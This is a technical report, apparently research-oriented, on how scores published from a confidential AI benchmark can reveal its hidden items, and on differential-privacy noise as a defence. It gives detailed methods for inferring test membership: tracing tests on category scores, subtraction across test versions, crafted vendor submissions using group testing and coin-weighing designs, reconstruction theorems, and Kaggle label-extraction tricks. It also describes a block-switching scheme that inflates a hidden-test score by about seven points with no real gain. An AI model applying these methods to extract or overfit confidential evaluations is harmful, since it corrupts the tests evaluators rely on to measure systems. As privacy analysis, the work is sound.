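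Wang's measurements suggest that these numbers are about right. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically caused less than half as much error in the gap between two models' scores as run-to-run luck did. On that basis, each pattern other than general difficulty would count as less than a fifth of a system, and the 30 systems together would count as fewer than seven (own calculation). But these results depend on the models' settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions caused more error than luck did when the models were set to answer less randomly, so each pattern would count as more than half a system.

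Wang recommends running each question several times and averaging the results, because this makes small differences between models easier to detect, but it also makes members easier to detect. If our evaluator published averages over five runs, the effective number would rise from 5.8 to about 15 (own calculation).

Test settings add uncertainty to the candidate's results that repeated runs cannot remove. The evaluator chose one prompt, one set of tools and one method of extracting the answer, and the attacker may not know which. A setting can affect many items at once. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when it answered each independently. Links appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same random seed or worked examples in the prompt. A prompt that moves a whole score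 by one point has four times the effect of a single member on our test.

The attacker gets no results from a system its developer has withdrawn. If 12 of our 30 systems were no longer available, the best test's effective number would fall from 5.8 to 3.8 (own calculation). An attack can still work with incomplete records. In *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024) attacked counts of how many phone users were in each place at each hour. Even with noise added to the counts, an attacker who knew a random 10% of a person's visits ranked members above non-members 84% of the time, in groups of 1,000 people. But those counts covered many places and hours, whereas 10% of a candidate's record on our table is three results.

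### Category scores

So far each system has had one score, but many evaluators also publish scores by subject, each averaged over fewer items. Suppose our evaluator divides the 200 items into 20 categories of ten and publishes every category score. A member shifts its category's score by five points, compared with a quarter of a point for the overall score. With 30 independent systems, there are three systems per item in each category, so the gap between members and non-members is 1.73 standard deviations. The tracing test then identifies about half of the members at a 5% false-positive rate.

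The table below compares the two kinds of score (own calculation). "Correlated" means r = 0.4, and "random" means half of the variance comes from random variation between runs. Where answers are random, the attacker runs the candidate many times.

| Systems' answers | Attacker's test | Effective systems | Members caught, 200-item score | Members caught, 10-item category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, repeatable | Simple | 30 | 10% | 53% |
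| Correlated, repeatable | Simple | 5.3 | 7% | 18% |
| Correlated, repeatable | Uses correlations | 30 | 10% | 53% |
| Correlated, random | Simple | 1.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Correlated, random | Uses correlations | 5.8 | 7% | 19% |
| Correlated, random, evaluator averages five runs | Uses correlations | 15 | 9% | 34% |

These differences hardly matter for the full test, because every version of the attack is weak there, but they determine whether the leak from a ten-item category is minor or serious. Correlation and randomness give an evaluator some protection, but the evaluator does not control them and an attacker can partly undo them.

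An attacker can also draw conclusions from small categories without statistics. If a system scores ten out of ten in a category, the attacker can rule out any candidate item that the system reliably fails. Such scores are rare at a 50% pass rate, but a system with a 90% pass rate would get a perfect score on about a third of ten-item categories (own calculation), so a table of 30 such systems would contain about ten perfect scores per category.

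Category scores also make it conceivable to reconstruct the test, although the 30 overall scores carry far too little information for that. This assumes that the attacker can sort the pool of 10,000 questions into the same 20 categories, with 500 in each. In each category, the 30 scores out of ten carry at most 104 bits, and identifying the ten test questions among the 500 takes about 68 (own calculation). Counting bits therefore no longer rules out an attack, but one could still fail because correlated and random answers reduce the information.

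Withholding the score for the most sensitive category may not keep it secret. If the evaluator publishes the overall score and the other 19 of the 20 category scores, anyone can calculate the missing one by subtraction.

### Changes between versions of a test

Subtraction also works on scores published at different times. Evaluators sometimes have to remove an item because it has leaked or its answer key is wrong. Suppose a system scores 49.5%, or 99 out of 200, and the evaluator then removes one item and publishes the new score. If the system had passed that item, it now has 98 out of 199, or 49.2%. If it had failed, it has 99 out of 199, or 49.7%. Thirty such pairs of scores reveal the removed item's complete record, as the insider's subtraction did, but this attacker doesn't need to know any of the other 199 items.

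This works only if the evaluator recalculates the scores from saved results. If it runs every system again, and half of the variance comes from chance differences between runs, the number of items passed typically changes by about seven through chance alone (own calculation), which is enough to hide the effect of one item. But recalculating takes less work and is the natural choice for a small correction.

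Replacing an item hides more than removing one. If the number of passes rises by one, the system must have failed the old item and passed the new one. A drop of one means the reverse. If the number stays the same, the system either passed both or failed both, and the score doesn't show which.

Removing several items together doesn't solve the problem, because the difference between the two tables gives the exact score on the removed group. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the answers in its main dataset as possible errors. The same share of our test would be 11 items. If the evaluator removed all 11 at once, a reader with 30 independent systems that give repeatable answers would identify about half of them at a 5% false-positive rate (own calculation). A vendor gains little by training on the removed items because they are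 no longer in the test, but any hazardous ones still show what the evaluator thought worth asking.

### Attacks designed for a few statistics

Membership attacks on published averages have mostly relied on far more statistics than people. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) studied the opposite case, a small fixed set of counts. They took ten areas with more than 4,540 residents each from a file of US census records. In each area they treated a random tenth of the people as the private dataset and gave the attacker the other nine tenths as reference data. They then published counts, such as the number of women of a given age, with one count for every four people in the private dataset.

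The attack has two stages. The first treats the published counts as a set of equations and uses integer programming, a method for solving problems in whole numbers, to check whether only one answer about the target is possible. If more than one is possible, the second stage simulates 20,000 datasets from the reference data, calculates the same counts for each, and trains a simple classifier to recognise the target's effect on the counts.

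Mao and colleagues mainly used the attack to infer whether the file listed a person as Hispanic. They assigned that label at random, so an attacker without the counts could do no better than a coin flip. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the attack had a true-positive rate of 14%. When adapted to infer membership, it ranked a member above a non-member 85% of the time and identified 10% of members at the same false-positive rate.

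That is much better than the tracing formula predicts. With one independent statistic for every four records and rates near 50%, a tracing test ranks a member above a non-member only 64% of the time, and identifies about 0.5% of members at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand (own calculation). A likely reason is that many census counts cover small groups. If the count of 83-year-old women in the private dataset is zero, no woman of that age can be a member, and if it is one, a woman of that age is easier to identify as a member.

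The results therefore provide little evidence about 30 overall scores near 50%, each of which depends on all 200 items. They are more relevant to category scores and to systems that pass or fail nearly everything. The method can also be applied to AI scores. An attacker with a large reference pool could assemble thousands of mock tests, half of them containing the candidate, and calculate the scores that the 30 systems would have received on each. A classifier trained on those scores would learn the correlations between systems, so the attacker wouldn't have to estimate all 435 separately. In the census experiments, a simpler attack that treated each count as separate evidence did significantly worse.

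A brief search of the research literature and the web found no published tracing test on an AI leaderboard, so the percentages given here for AI tests are predictions from theory. A researcher could check them with a public benchmark instead of a confidential test. OpenEval has results for as many as 252 models on some datasets. The researcher could hide 200 items from one of these datasets and try to identify them from the models' average scores. With 252 independent models, the simple tracing test should identify about 30% of the hidden items at a 5% false-positive rate. If the models are correlated at 0.4, it should identify only about 7% (own calculation). The experiment would also show how much of that difference a better attack can recover.

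## What a vendor can learn by choosing its submissions

A vendor can build a system to reveal something about a particular item, while a reader has only the systems the evaluator tested, which nobody built for that purpose.

Suppose a vendor wants to know whether a candidate item is in a 200-item test, and its system passes that item. The vendor submits the system and scores 50.0%, or 100 items. It then submits a second version that deliberately fails the candidate and gives the same answers to everything else. The second score is 49.5% if the candidate is in the test and 50.0% if it isn't. For a test of n items, the two scores differ by 1/n if the candidate is a member and are equal otherwise, so two exact scores are enough to determine membership.

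A reader would need far more scores, because the small shift that one member causes is hard to distinguish from random variation in which items the evaluator drew. The vendor's two submissions give identical answers to the other 199 items, so subtracting one score from the other removes that variation.

The second version can also fail a whole set of candidate items at once. If the score falls by 1.5 points, three items from that set are in the test. The vendor could get the same count from a single score by submitting a system that passes only the items in the set. Either way, the vendor is using the pass rate as a counting query, which measures the share of the test's items that belong to a set the vendor chose.

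Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain that queries of this kind treat all records alike. An attacker can ask how many records have a given property, but can't ask about "record 37". But some properties, such as the full text of a question, are so specific that only one record could have them.

### How many scores a search takes

Checking 10,000 candidates one at a time would take 10,001 submissions, including the unaltered one. Checking many candidates with each submission would take fewer, but the reduction is limited because a score on 200 items carries at most log₂(201), or 7.65, bits of information.

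*Efficient Deterministic Quantitative Group Testing for Precise Information Retrieval* (2021) sets out the general argument. Every possible hidden set must produce a different sequence of answers, or the attacker could not tell two sets apart. With t answers that each take one of α values, αᵗ must therefore be at least the number of possible sets. There are about 2¹⁴⁰⁹ ways to choose 200 items from 10,000, so a vendor needs at least 185 scores to find all the members (own calculation).

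An attack is unlikely to reach that limit, because all 201 possible scores would have to be equally probable. If the vendor asks about a random half of the pool, the number of members in that half is nearly always between 80 and 120. Such a score carries about 4.9 bits, and at that rate the search takes about 290 scores (own calculation). *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of methods for finding a few special items by testing many together, gives a formula for plans that the attacker fixes in advance. Finding k members among N candidates takes about 2k log(N/k) / log k exact counts, which comes to 295 here (own calculation). A vendor that plans each submission after seeing the previous score might need fewer, but would still need at least 185.

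### Weighing coins

The limits above give the minimum number of scores a vendor needs, and an old puzzle shows how many are enough. Someone has N coins, some of them counterfeit, and knows how much each kind weighs. A spring scale gives the total weight of any group of coins, and therefore the exact number of counterfeits in it. The puzzle is to identify every counterfeit in as few weighings as possible. For a vendor, the coins are candidates, the counterfeits are test items and each weighing is a submission.

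Three weighings are enough to identify the counterfeits among four coins, A, B, C and D. The first group is A and B, the second is A and C, and the third is B, C and D. Suppose the first two groups contain one counterfeit each. Then either A is counterfeit and B and C are genuine, or A is genuine and B and C are counterfeit. In the first case the third group contains zero or one counterfeit, depending on D. In the second it contains two or three. The third count therefore identifies every coin. The other results are easier to work out.

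The saving grows with the number of coins. According to *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (Kim, 2012), Erdős and Rényi proved in 1963 that about 2N/log₂(N) weighings are necessary for N coins when the number of counterfeits is unknown. Cantor and Mills, and also Lindström, then showed that this number is sufficient. For 1,000 candidates, the formula gives roughly 200 scores. The formula becomes accurate only as N grows, and an explicit design that Kim builds on takes 256 weighings for up to 1,024 coins and 32 for up to 80 (own calculation).

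A vendor could use 32 well-chosen submissions to work out exactly which of 80 candidates are in the test, whereas a reader can learn very little from 30 published scores. The vendor can choose all 32 submissions in advance, so withholding the scores until the last submission is in would not prevent this.

The vendor still has to work out the members from the counts, which can be hard. *Quantitative Group Testing and Pooled Data in the Linear Regime* (2024) reports that for randomly chosen groups, the best known algorithms need more counts than the theoretical minimum, by a factor that grows with log N. Carefully designed groups avoid this problem. Errors in the scores slow the vendor down more. If each count contains independent random error, identifying every member takes on the order of N log N counts instead of N/log N.

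### Reconstruction from inexact scores

An attacker rarely needs to classify every candidate correctly. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim asked how large the errors must be to stop an attacker from classifying most candidates correctly. They proved two theorems, which apply to membership if the secret about each candidate is whether it is in the test.

In the first theorem, the attacker asks how many members are in each possible subset of the N candidates and receives counts that are wrong by at most αN, where α is a small fraction. The attacker then picks any list of members that fits all the counts to within that error. This list is wrong about at most 4αN candidates, so if α is 5%, it is right about at least 80% of them.

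To see why, suppose the attacker's list leaves out a large group of real members. One of the queries covered exactly that group. Its true count is the size of the group, but the list implies a count of zero. If the group contains more than 2αN items, no published count can be within αN of both, so the attacker would have rejected the list. The same argument limits the number of non-members on the list.

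This attack takes 2ᴺ queries, which is impossible for even 100 candidates. The attack in the second theorem needs a number of random queries that grows only in proportion to N, but the answers must be more accurate. The error in each count must be small compared with √N, or with 1/√N when the count is given as a share of the candidates. Dwork and colleagues describe a later version by Dwork and Yekhanin, in which an attacker classifies at least 90% of the candidates correctly with 2N queries if the error in each share is below 1/(13√N).

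In that version, the vendor would submit systems in pairs. Each pair splits the candidates into two groups. One system passes the first group, the other passes the second, and the vendor records the first system's score minus the second's. The groups are chosen so that any two candidates are together in exactly half of the pairs. To judge one candidate, the vendor adds the differences from pairs where the candidate was in the first group and subtracts the differences from the other pairs. The candidate's own effect accumulates across the pairs, while every other candidate's effect cancels and the errors partly cancel.

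Suppose a vendor has 400 candidates, including all 200 items in our test. The evaluator rounds scores to whole percentages, which changes a count by at most one item. With 800 submissions, the vendor would classify at least 96% of the candidates correctly. It would still be guaranteed to classify at least 90% correctly until the errors in the scores reached about three quarters of a percentage point (own calculation). Rounding is therefore a weak defence against anyone who can submit hundreds of systems, just as it is against the tracing test.

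Cohen and colleagues compare the √N condition with sampling error, the variation due to chance in drawing a sample. If errors are well below that level, an attacker with enough answers can reconstruct the data. Errors above it defeat this attack, though not every attack on privacy.

The theorem is less worrying when few candidates are members. In a pool of 10,000 candidates with 200 members, an attacker who labels every candidate a non-member is already 98% accurate, so a guarantee of 90% accuracy doesn't help the attacker. The theorem matters when a vendor has already narrowed the pool to candidates with a good chance of being in the test.

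### Hidden labels in machine-learning competitions

Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on machine-learning competitions. In a typical Kaggle contest, entrants receive unlabelled examples, such as medical images, and submit a guess at the label of each one. The website returns a score, and entrants can try again. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how to run such contests, calls repeated scoring on one hidden test a slow information leak. It says Kaggle reserves part of each test for the final ranking so that nobody can win by using the scores to work out the labels.

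The simplest attack, called boosting, uses random submissions. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, credits it to Blum and Hardt. Suppose there are 200 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits 64 sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. Each kept set matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The vote would get about 63% of the hidden labels right (own calculation), but it would be right only half the time on new labels.

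Boosting works with rounded scores, because the attacker only has to know which sets scored above average. But it wastes most of the information in an exact score. With the coin-weighing design, about 64 submissions would recover 192 yes-or-no labels with certainty (own calculation).

*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) derives how far k submissions can raise a score on n hidden labels. With two possible answers, the gain over guessing is on the order of √(k/n). With m possible answers and few submissions, it is on the order of √(k/(mn)), which helps explain why repeated use has done less damage to well-known image tests with many categories.

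Acharya and Suresh's method for small k extends the vendor's subtraction from one item to a block. The attacker divides the test into blocks and first submits "2" for every item. Each later submission switches one more block from "2" to "1". If the score rises, "1" is the more common answer in that block, and the attacker uses it for the whole block in the final submission. The attacker can choose every submission except the final one in advance, and Acharya and Suresh found that adapting these submissions to earlier scores would not help.

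Whitehill tried a stronger attack on a real contest. In 2017, Kaggle ran a competition to sort cervical scans into three categories, with 512 test images in the first stage and up to five scored submissions a day. Whitehill worked out the labels in small batches, mostly six at a time, and had all 512 after fewer than 100 submissions. Whitehill reached fourth place among 848 entrants without looking at an image or training a classifier, but fell to 225th in the final ranking, which included images that the earlier scores had not covered.

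A second attack by Whitehill is closer to the vendor's problem, because the website scores only some of the examples and the attacker doesn't know which. The attacker first gives every example an equal probability for each category, which produces a known score whatever the labels are. Changing the guess for one example then changes the score only if that example is scored, so the attacker can infer membership by choosing what to submit. From the size of the change, the attacker can also estimate how many examples the website scores, and can then test small batches for both membership and labels.

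Whitehill simulated this attack on 2,048 examples, of which 512 counted towards the score. When the score was published to one decimal place, the attacker got 39% of the labels right, compared with 33% by guessing. With three decimal places the attacker got 59% right, and with five, 94%.

### Why log-loss leaks more than a pass rate

Whitehill's contest used log-loss rather than pass rates. For each item, a system gives a probability to each possible answer. The score is the average over all items of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the system gave to the right answer.

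In a pass rate, every item contributes either zero or one, so the total shows how many candidates are in the test but not which ones. With log-loss, a vendor can choose a different probability for each candidate, so that each one in the test changes the total by a different amount. This is like choosing the weights of the counterfeit coins. If they weigh 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams and genuine coins weigh nothing, a total of 11 grams can only come from the 8, 2 and 1 gram coins.

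In principle, one log-loss score can reveal every label in a test. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal et al., 2021) proves this with prime numbers. For five yes-or-no labels, the attacker gives "yes" the probabilities 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12, whose numerators are the first five primes. If the second, third and fifth answers are "yes", the probabilities assigned to the correct answers multiply to 165/6,912. The denominator is the same whatever the labels are, so the attacker can calculate the numerator from the score. No set of primes other than 3, 5 and 11 multiplies to 165, so the numerator identifies the three "yes" answers.

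This assumes that the evaluator publishes the score to unlimited precision. With more labels the numbers become enormous, and rounding erases the differences between them. Whitehill could not find probabilities that separated seven labels at a time. Six three-way labels carry 9.5 bits, only slightly more than the 9.0 bits that are the most a pass rate on 512 images could carry (own calculation). The attack therefore gained much less from log-loss than the theory allows.

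In *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy*, Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) count the possible scores to find how much a given number of digits can reveal. The table below applies the same reasoning to finding 200 members among 10,000 candidates (own calculation). The last column gives the fewest scores that could be enough, but a real attack would need more.

| Published score | Possible values | Most bits per score | Fewest scores |
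|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate to the nearest five points | 21 | 4.4 | 321 |
| Pass rate to the nearest point | 101 | 6.7 | 212 |
| Exact pass rate | 201 | 7.65 | 185 |
| Log-loss to five digits | 100,000 | 16.6 | 85 |
| Log-loss to 15 digits | 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 29 |

Measures other than log-loss also have this weakness. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends the attack to a broad class of measures, including squared error, and to inexact scores, as long as the maximum error is known. AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, can also reveal labels. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) considers an entrant who scores 0.985 on 100 examples and knows that 55 are positive. The entrant can be certain that the seven examples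 ranked lowest are negative and the 17 ranked highest are positive.

Our table contains only pass rates, but partial credit brings back some of the extra leak. Suppose each item carries up to ten marks, and the vendor's system can earn exactly one mark on one candidate, two on a second and four on a third. If the rest of the score stays fixed, the vendor can tell from the total which of the three are in the test, whereas a pass rate would reveal only how many. In practice, a vendor would find it hard to earn an exact mark from a human or AI grader.

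### What carries over to a confidential test

Entrants in these competitions usually had the questions but not the labels, whereas a vendor has neither. Cohen and colleagues point out that the reconstruction theorems still apply when the hidden data are an unknown subset of a known collection, but the vendor must have that collection. If the evaluator wrote all 200 items from scratch and never released them, the vendor has no candidates to test.

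A vendor that has the right candidates must also get its system to recognise them, even if the evaluator has reworded a question or put its own instructions around it. If the system fails to recognise a test item, the score doesn't change and the vendor wrongly concludes that the item is absent. A system that looks for anything similar would avoid this mistake but might react to a different question on the same subject.

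The unaltered system must also pass the candidate item, because if both versions fail it, their scores will be equal whether or not the item is in the test. The vendor can ensure a pass on a multiple-choice question by storing the answer, but this may be impossible for a task that takes an agent hours or one whose marking rule the vendor doesn't know.

Randomness in the system's answers also makes membership harder to detect. If half of the variance in results comes from random variation between runs, the vendor would need about 310 pairs of submissions to detect one member with 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate (own calculation). But the vendor can make its own system give the same answer every time, which a reader can't do. This is easier for short questions than for agent tasks, where the environment can also change between runs.

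An evaluator may not notice such an attack if the vendor submits two ordinary systems that differ on a few items, though a system that fails everything except a chosen set of candidates would look odd. The second 2021 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues shows how to add a label-inference attack to an ordinary neural network so that the model looks harmless.

The most obvious constraint on the vendor is the number of submissions. At NIST's pace of one face recognition entry every four months, 185 scores would take about 62 years (own calculation). Entrants in other tests have received far more scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the organisers had by then given entrants about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles, and that each score could reveal a "tiny but non-zero" amount about the puzzles. Together, those scores could have carried up to 66,000 bits (own calculation), although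 they went to many separate teams, presumably with no common plan. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the successor test uses separate puzzles for intermediate and final scores.

Commercial developers also make repeated submissions when they can. *NitiBench+* cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The audit found that providers tested dozens of private variants and published the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses simulations to show that this practice raises a provider's ranking and can lift a weaker family of models above a stronger one. On our test, the best of 30 equally good variants would score about five points too high if their scores differed only by chance between runs (own calculation). A vendor could gain that much without holding any candidates or trying to attack the test.

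A vendor could gain more by deliberately using the block method. Acharya and Suresh extended that method to tests whose questions the attacker has never seen. Their attacker assigns every possible question to a block at random, and the submitted system computes a question's block when it receives the question. This works as long as all the questions are different.

A vendor could use the same method to choose between the answers of two models. Suppose each model scores 50% and gives repeatable answers, and the two have a correlation of 0.4. The vendor divides all possible questions into 20 blocks, starts with the first model's answers and switches to the second's one block at a time. After 21 submissions, it knows which model did better on the test items in each block. A combined system that uses the better model for each block would score about 57% on this test but still 50% on a new one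 (own calculation), and the vendor would not have learned which questions the test contains.

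## The privacy bound on one published score

Differential privacy, the guarantee from the introduction, limits all of these attacks at once, along with any that the evaluator has never heard of. Blocking each known attack separately could miss the unknown ones. In return for this protection, the evaluator has to accept some randomness in the score.

### Swapping one item

Imagine two tests of 200 items that differ in only one. Test A contains a candidate item, and test B has another item in its place. The evaluator runs the same system on one of them and publishes a score through a procedure that involves chance, so each test gives every possible published score some probability. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of tests and every set S of possible scores,

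Pr[score in S, from test A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[score in S, from test B] + δ

Suppose first that δ is zero. At ε = 0, the two tests must give the same probabilities. Since 200 swaps can turn any test into any other, every test would then give each score the same probability, and publishing scores would be pointless. At ε = 0.1, a swap can make a published result at most 10.5% more likely. At ε = 1, a swap can make the result at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 3, at most 20 times as likely.

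A positive δ allows rare exceptions. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, note that δ is typically below 1/n, where n is the number of records. To see why, suppose an evaluator picks one of its 200 items at random and publishes the full text. Swapping an item changes the result only if the evaluator picks that item, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/200, even though it exposes an item every time. A sensible δ is therefore far below 1/n, and the noise described below doesn't need a positive δ.

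Some software uses another version of the definition, in which test B lacks the candidate. A swap is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under that version is only 2ε for swaps. *Beyond Membership* (2025) warns that common libraries for training private models count privacy loss this way, and that their users may overestimate how well they hide the contents of a record an attacker knows is there. The swap version suits a confidential test better, because attackers usually know how many items it has.

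### From the definition to an attack's success

An attack on one score is a rule that calls the candidate a member when the score falls in some set S. Its true-positive rate is the probability of S when the test contains the candidate, and its false-positive rate is the probability of S when it doesn't. The definition therefore becomes a limit on the attack:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

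*That which we call private* (2019) takes this limit from earlier work by Hall and colleagues. The cautious attack in the introduction caught 10% of members and wrongly flagged one outsider in a thousand. With δ = 0, an attack can reach those rates only if ε is at least 4.6 (own calculation).

Humphries and colleagues use a second inequality to limit the advantage. The definition also applies to the scores that make the attack answer "non-member", which gives

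1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true-positive rate) + δ

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

With δ = 0 and ε = 1, the newest bound limits the advantage to at most 0.46. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* proved an earlier, looser limit of e^ε − 1, which is 1.72 at ε = 1, above the largest possible advantage of 1. *That which we call private* lowered the limit to 1 − e^−ε, or 0.63. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), the newest bound cannot be improved in general, because some procedures let an attacker reach it. It also holds against an attacker who chooses the other 199 items and both candidates.

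Bayes' rule turns the definition into a limit on an attacker's belief that a candidate is in the test. After seeing the score, the attacker multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the score's probability if the candidate is in the test to its probability if the candidate isn't. When δ = 0, this ratio is at most e^ε. For example, a candidate with a 1% chance of being in the test has odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, the score can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of 2.7%. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the corresponding limit for any starting probability.

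The table shows these limits for a single score with δ = 0 (own calculation).

| ε | Most members caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Greatest advantage | A 1% chance rises to at most | A 50% chance rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.05 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 14% | 0.46 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 17% | 95% |

The same ε can look strong or weak depending on what the attacker already suspects. Suppose an attacker searches a pool of 10,000 questions that includes all 200 test items. At ε = 1, the attacker can expect at most about 5% of the questions on any list they produce to be test items (own calculation). An attacker who already considers two candidates equally likely could become 73% sure of one of them.

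There is no agreed value for ε. Breutigam and Reischuk (2025) report in *Statistical Privacy* that many researchers consider values below 1, while some organisations that publish real data use values above 5. They argue that any value above 1 is useless against an attacker who knows every other record. The table suggests this is too strict at 1.1 but about right at 3, where such an attacker could be correct 95% of the time.

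The limit on odds assumes that the attacker already knows which source the items came from. Suppose the evaluator drew all 200 items from one of ten old exams, each with 1,000 questions, and the attacker doesn't know which. Each question then has a 2% chance of being in the test. If one system scores 50% on the first exam but only 30% on each of the other nine, the attacker can identify the first exam from a published score near 50%. The chance that any question from that exam is in the test rises to 20%, a twelvefold increase in its odds (own calculation).

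This doesn't break the guarantee, because the evaluator's choice of exam is a general fact about the test, like its share of virology questions. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that differential privacy compares what an attacker learns from the data with what they would have learned if the person's record had been scrubbed first.

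### How much noise a pass rate needs

Swapping one item changes the number of items a system passes by at most one, so the pass rate changes by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point on our test. This maximum change is the sensitivity of the score, and it determines how much noise the evaluator needs to add.

The standard choice is Laplace noise. Its probability is highest at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, at a rate set by a number called its scale, b. If the true score is s, the probability density of publishing x is

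(1/2b) × e^(−|x − s|/b)

Two neighbouring tests have true scores at most 1/n apart, so the distances from those scores to any published score x also differ by at most 1/n. The densities at x under the two tests therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(1/(nb)). Setting b = 1/(nε) makes this factor e^ε, which satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

For 200 items and ε = 1, the noise scale is half a percentage point. Suppose a system's true score is 50.0% on test A and 49.5% on test B, and the evaluator publishes 51.0%. This is two scale lengths from A's score and three from B's, so it is about 2.7 (e) times as likely under test A as under test B. The exponential curve falls by the same proportion at every step, so a published 52% or 60% would give the same ratio, and no draw of the noise can reveal more than the limit.

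The Laplace noise here has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, which is √2 times its scale. The chance selection of items already causes an error of 3.5 points. The two errors are independent and combine to 3.6 points, so the noise makes the score almost no less accurate as an estimate of general ability. It affects a comparison between two systems slightly more, because each score has its own noise. If the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.4, the choice of items typically moves the gap between their scores by 3.9 points, and the noise raises that to 4.0 (own calculation).

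Stronger protection costs more, especially on short tests (own calculation).

| Items | Error from the choice of items | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 141 points | 14 points | 4.7 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 7.1 points | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points | 0.07 points | 0.02 points |

At pass rates near 50%, the noise equals the sampling error from the choice of items when the test has 8/ε² items, which is eight items at ε = 1 and 800 at ε = 0.1. The noise shrinks faster than the sampling error as a test grows, so a long test can have strong protection with little loss of accuracy, while a ten-item category score is barely usable even at ε = 1.

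These figures protect the items against one published score, and every further score on the same items adds to the loss.

The privacy bound also depends on the system answering each item separately. Suppose a vendor's system remembers earlier items during a run and fails every item once it has seen the candidate. If the candidate comes first, swapping in that one item could lower the score from 50% to zero, and noise of 0.7 points would not hide the drop. The evaluator can prevent this by starting a fresh copy of the system for every item. Ordinary randomness in the system's answers doesn't weaken the bound, because a swap still affects only the result on one item.

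The amount of noise needed depends on the scoring rule. If one task carries 5% of the marks, swapping it can move the score by five points, so the noise must be ten times larger than on our test. Average log-loss has no upper limit, because the loss on a single item grows without bound as the probability given to the right answer approaches zero. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, point out that the average of unbounded values can have infinite sensitivity, and mention cutting off extreme values as one remedy. An evaluator could treat every probability below 1% as 1%. The loss on each item would then be between 0 and 4.6, and swapping one item would move the average by at most 4.6/n (own calculation).

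After adding the noise, the evaluator can round or correct the noisy score without weakening the guarantee, a rule known as post-processing. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) applies this rule to scores that measure how similar stored records are to a query, adding noise and then replacing impossible values with the nearest valid ones. An evaluator could likewise change a noisy 100.4% to 100%, or round 50.37% to 50%. But it should add the noise before rounding. If it first rounds true scores to whole percentages, a swap can move the rounded score by a full point, and the noise has to be twice as large.

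### Why rounding alone is not enough

An exact score has no finite ε. If a system always scores 50.0% on test A and 49.5% on test B, the result "50.0%" has a probability of one on A and zero on B. The definition then requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which no ε can satisfy. Only δ = 1 would work, and every mechanism satisfies the definition at δ = 1.

The same problem affects a score that the evaluator has only rounded. Suppose it rounds to the nearest whole percentage, with halves going up. A system passes 99 items on test A and 98 on test B, so its true scores are 49.5% and 49.0%. The evaluator would publish 50% if it used A and 49% if it used B, so an insider who knows the other 199 items can tell which test the evaluator used.

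Coarser rounding makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With whole percentages, a change of one pass alters the published score half the time. With steps of five points, it does so one time in ten. In the other cases the insider learns nothing, so the average leak is smaller, but differential privacy has to hold for every pair of tests. A vendor can also find a rounding boundary by submitting versions that deliberately fail a few more items each time until the rounded score changes. It can then use that boundary to test a candidate.

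*Noiseless Privacy* (Farokhi, 2019) proposes an alternative definition of privacy that doesn't involve probability. It limits how many different results a procedure can produce as one record varies and the others stay fixed. Rounding can satisfy it if the steps are large enough. But for a pass rate, the definition hardly distinguishes good protection from none, because varying one item produces at most two results even when the score is exact. Any limit that allows two results therefore accepts the exact score, from which an insider can work out whether the system passed the missing item.

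### What the attacker doesn't know

The worst case is an insider who knows 199 of the 200 items. A reader who knows none of the other items gains an advantage of only about 0.03 from one exact score (own calculation), because the unknown items act as noise without the evaluator having to add any.

Attackers can fall anywhere between these two, as *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) observes for attacks on trained models. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compare them when the published result is a count. If records are independent, an attacker who knows some of them can subtract their contribution and get an exact count of the rest. Someone who knows 190 items in a 200-item test is therefore in the same position as someone who knows none in a ten-item test. This holds whether the attacker chose the known records or only saw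 them, so a freelance question-writer learns nothing extra from a single score by writing unusual items.

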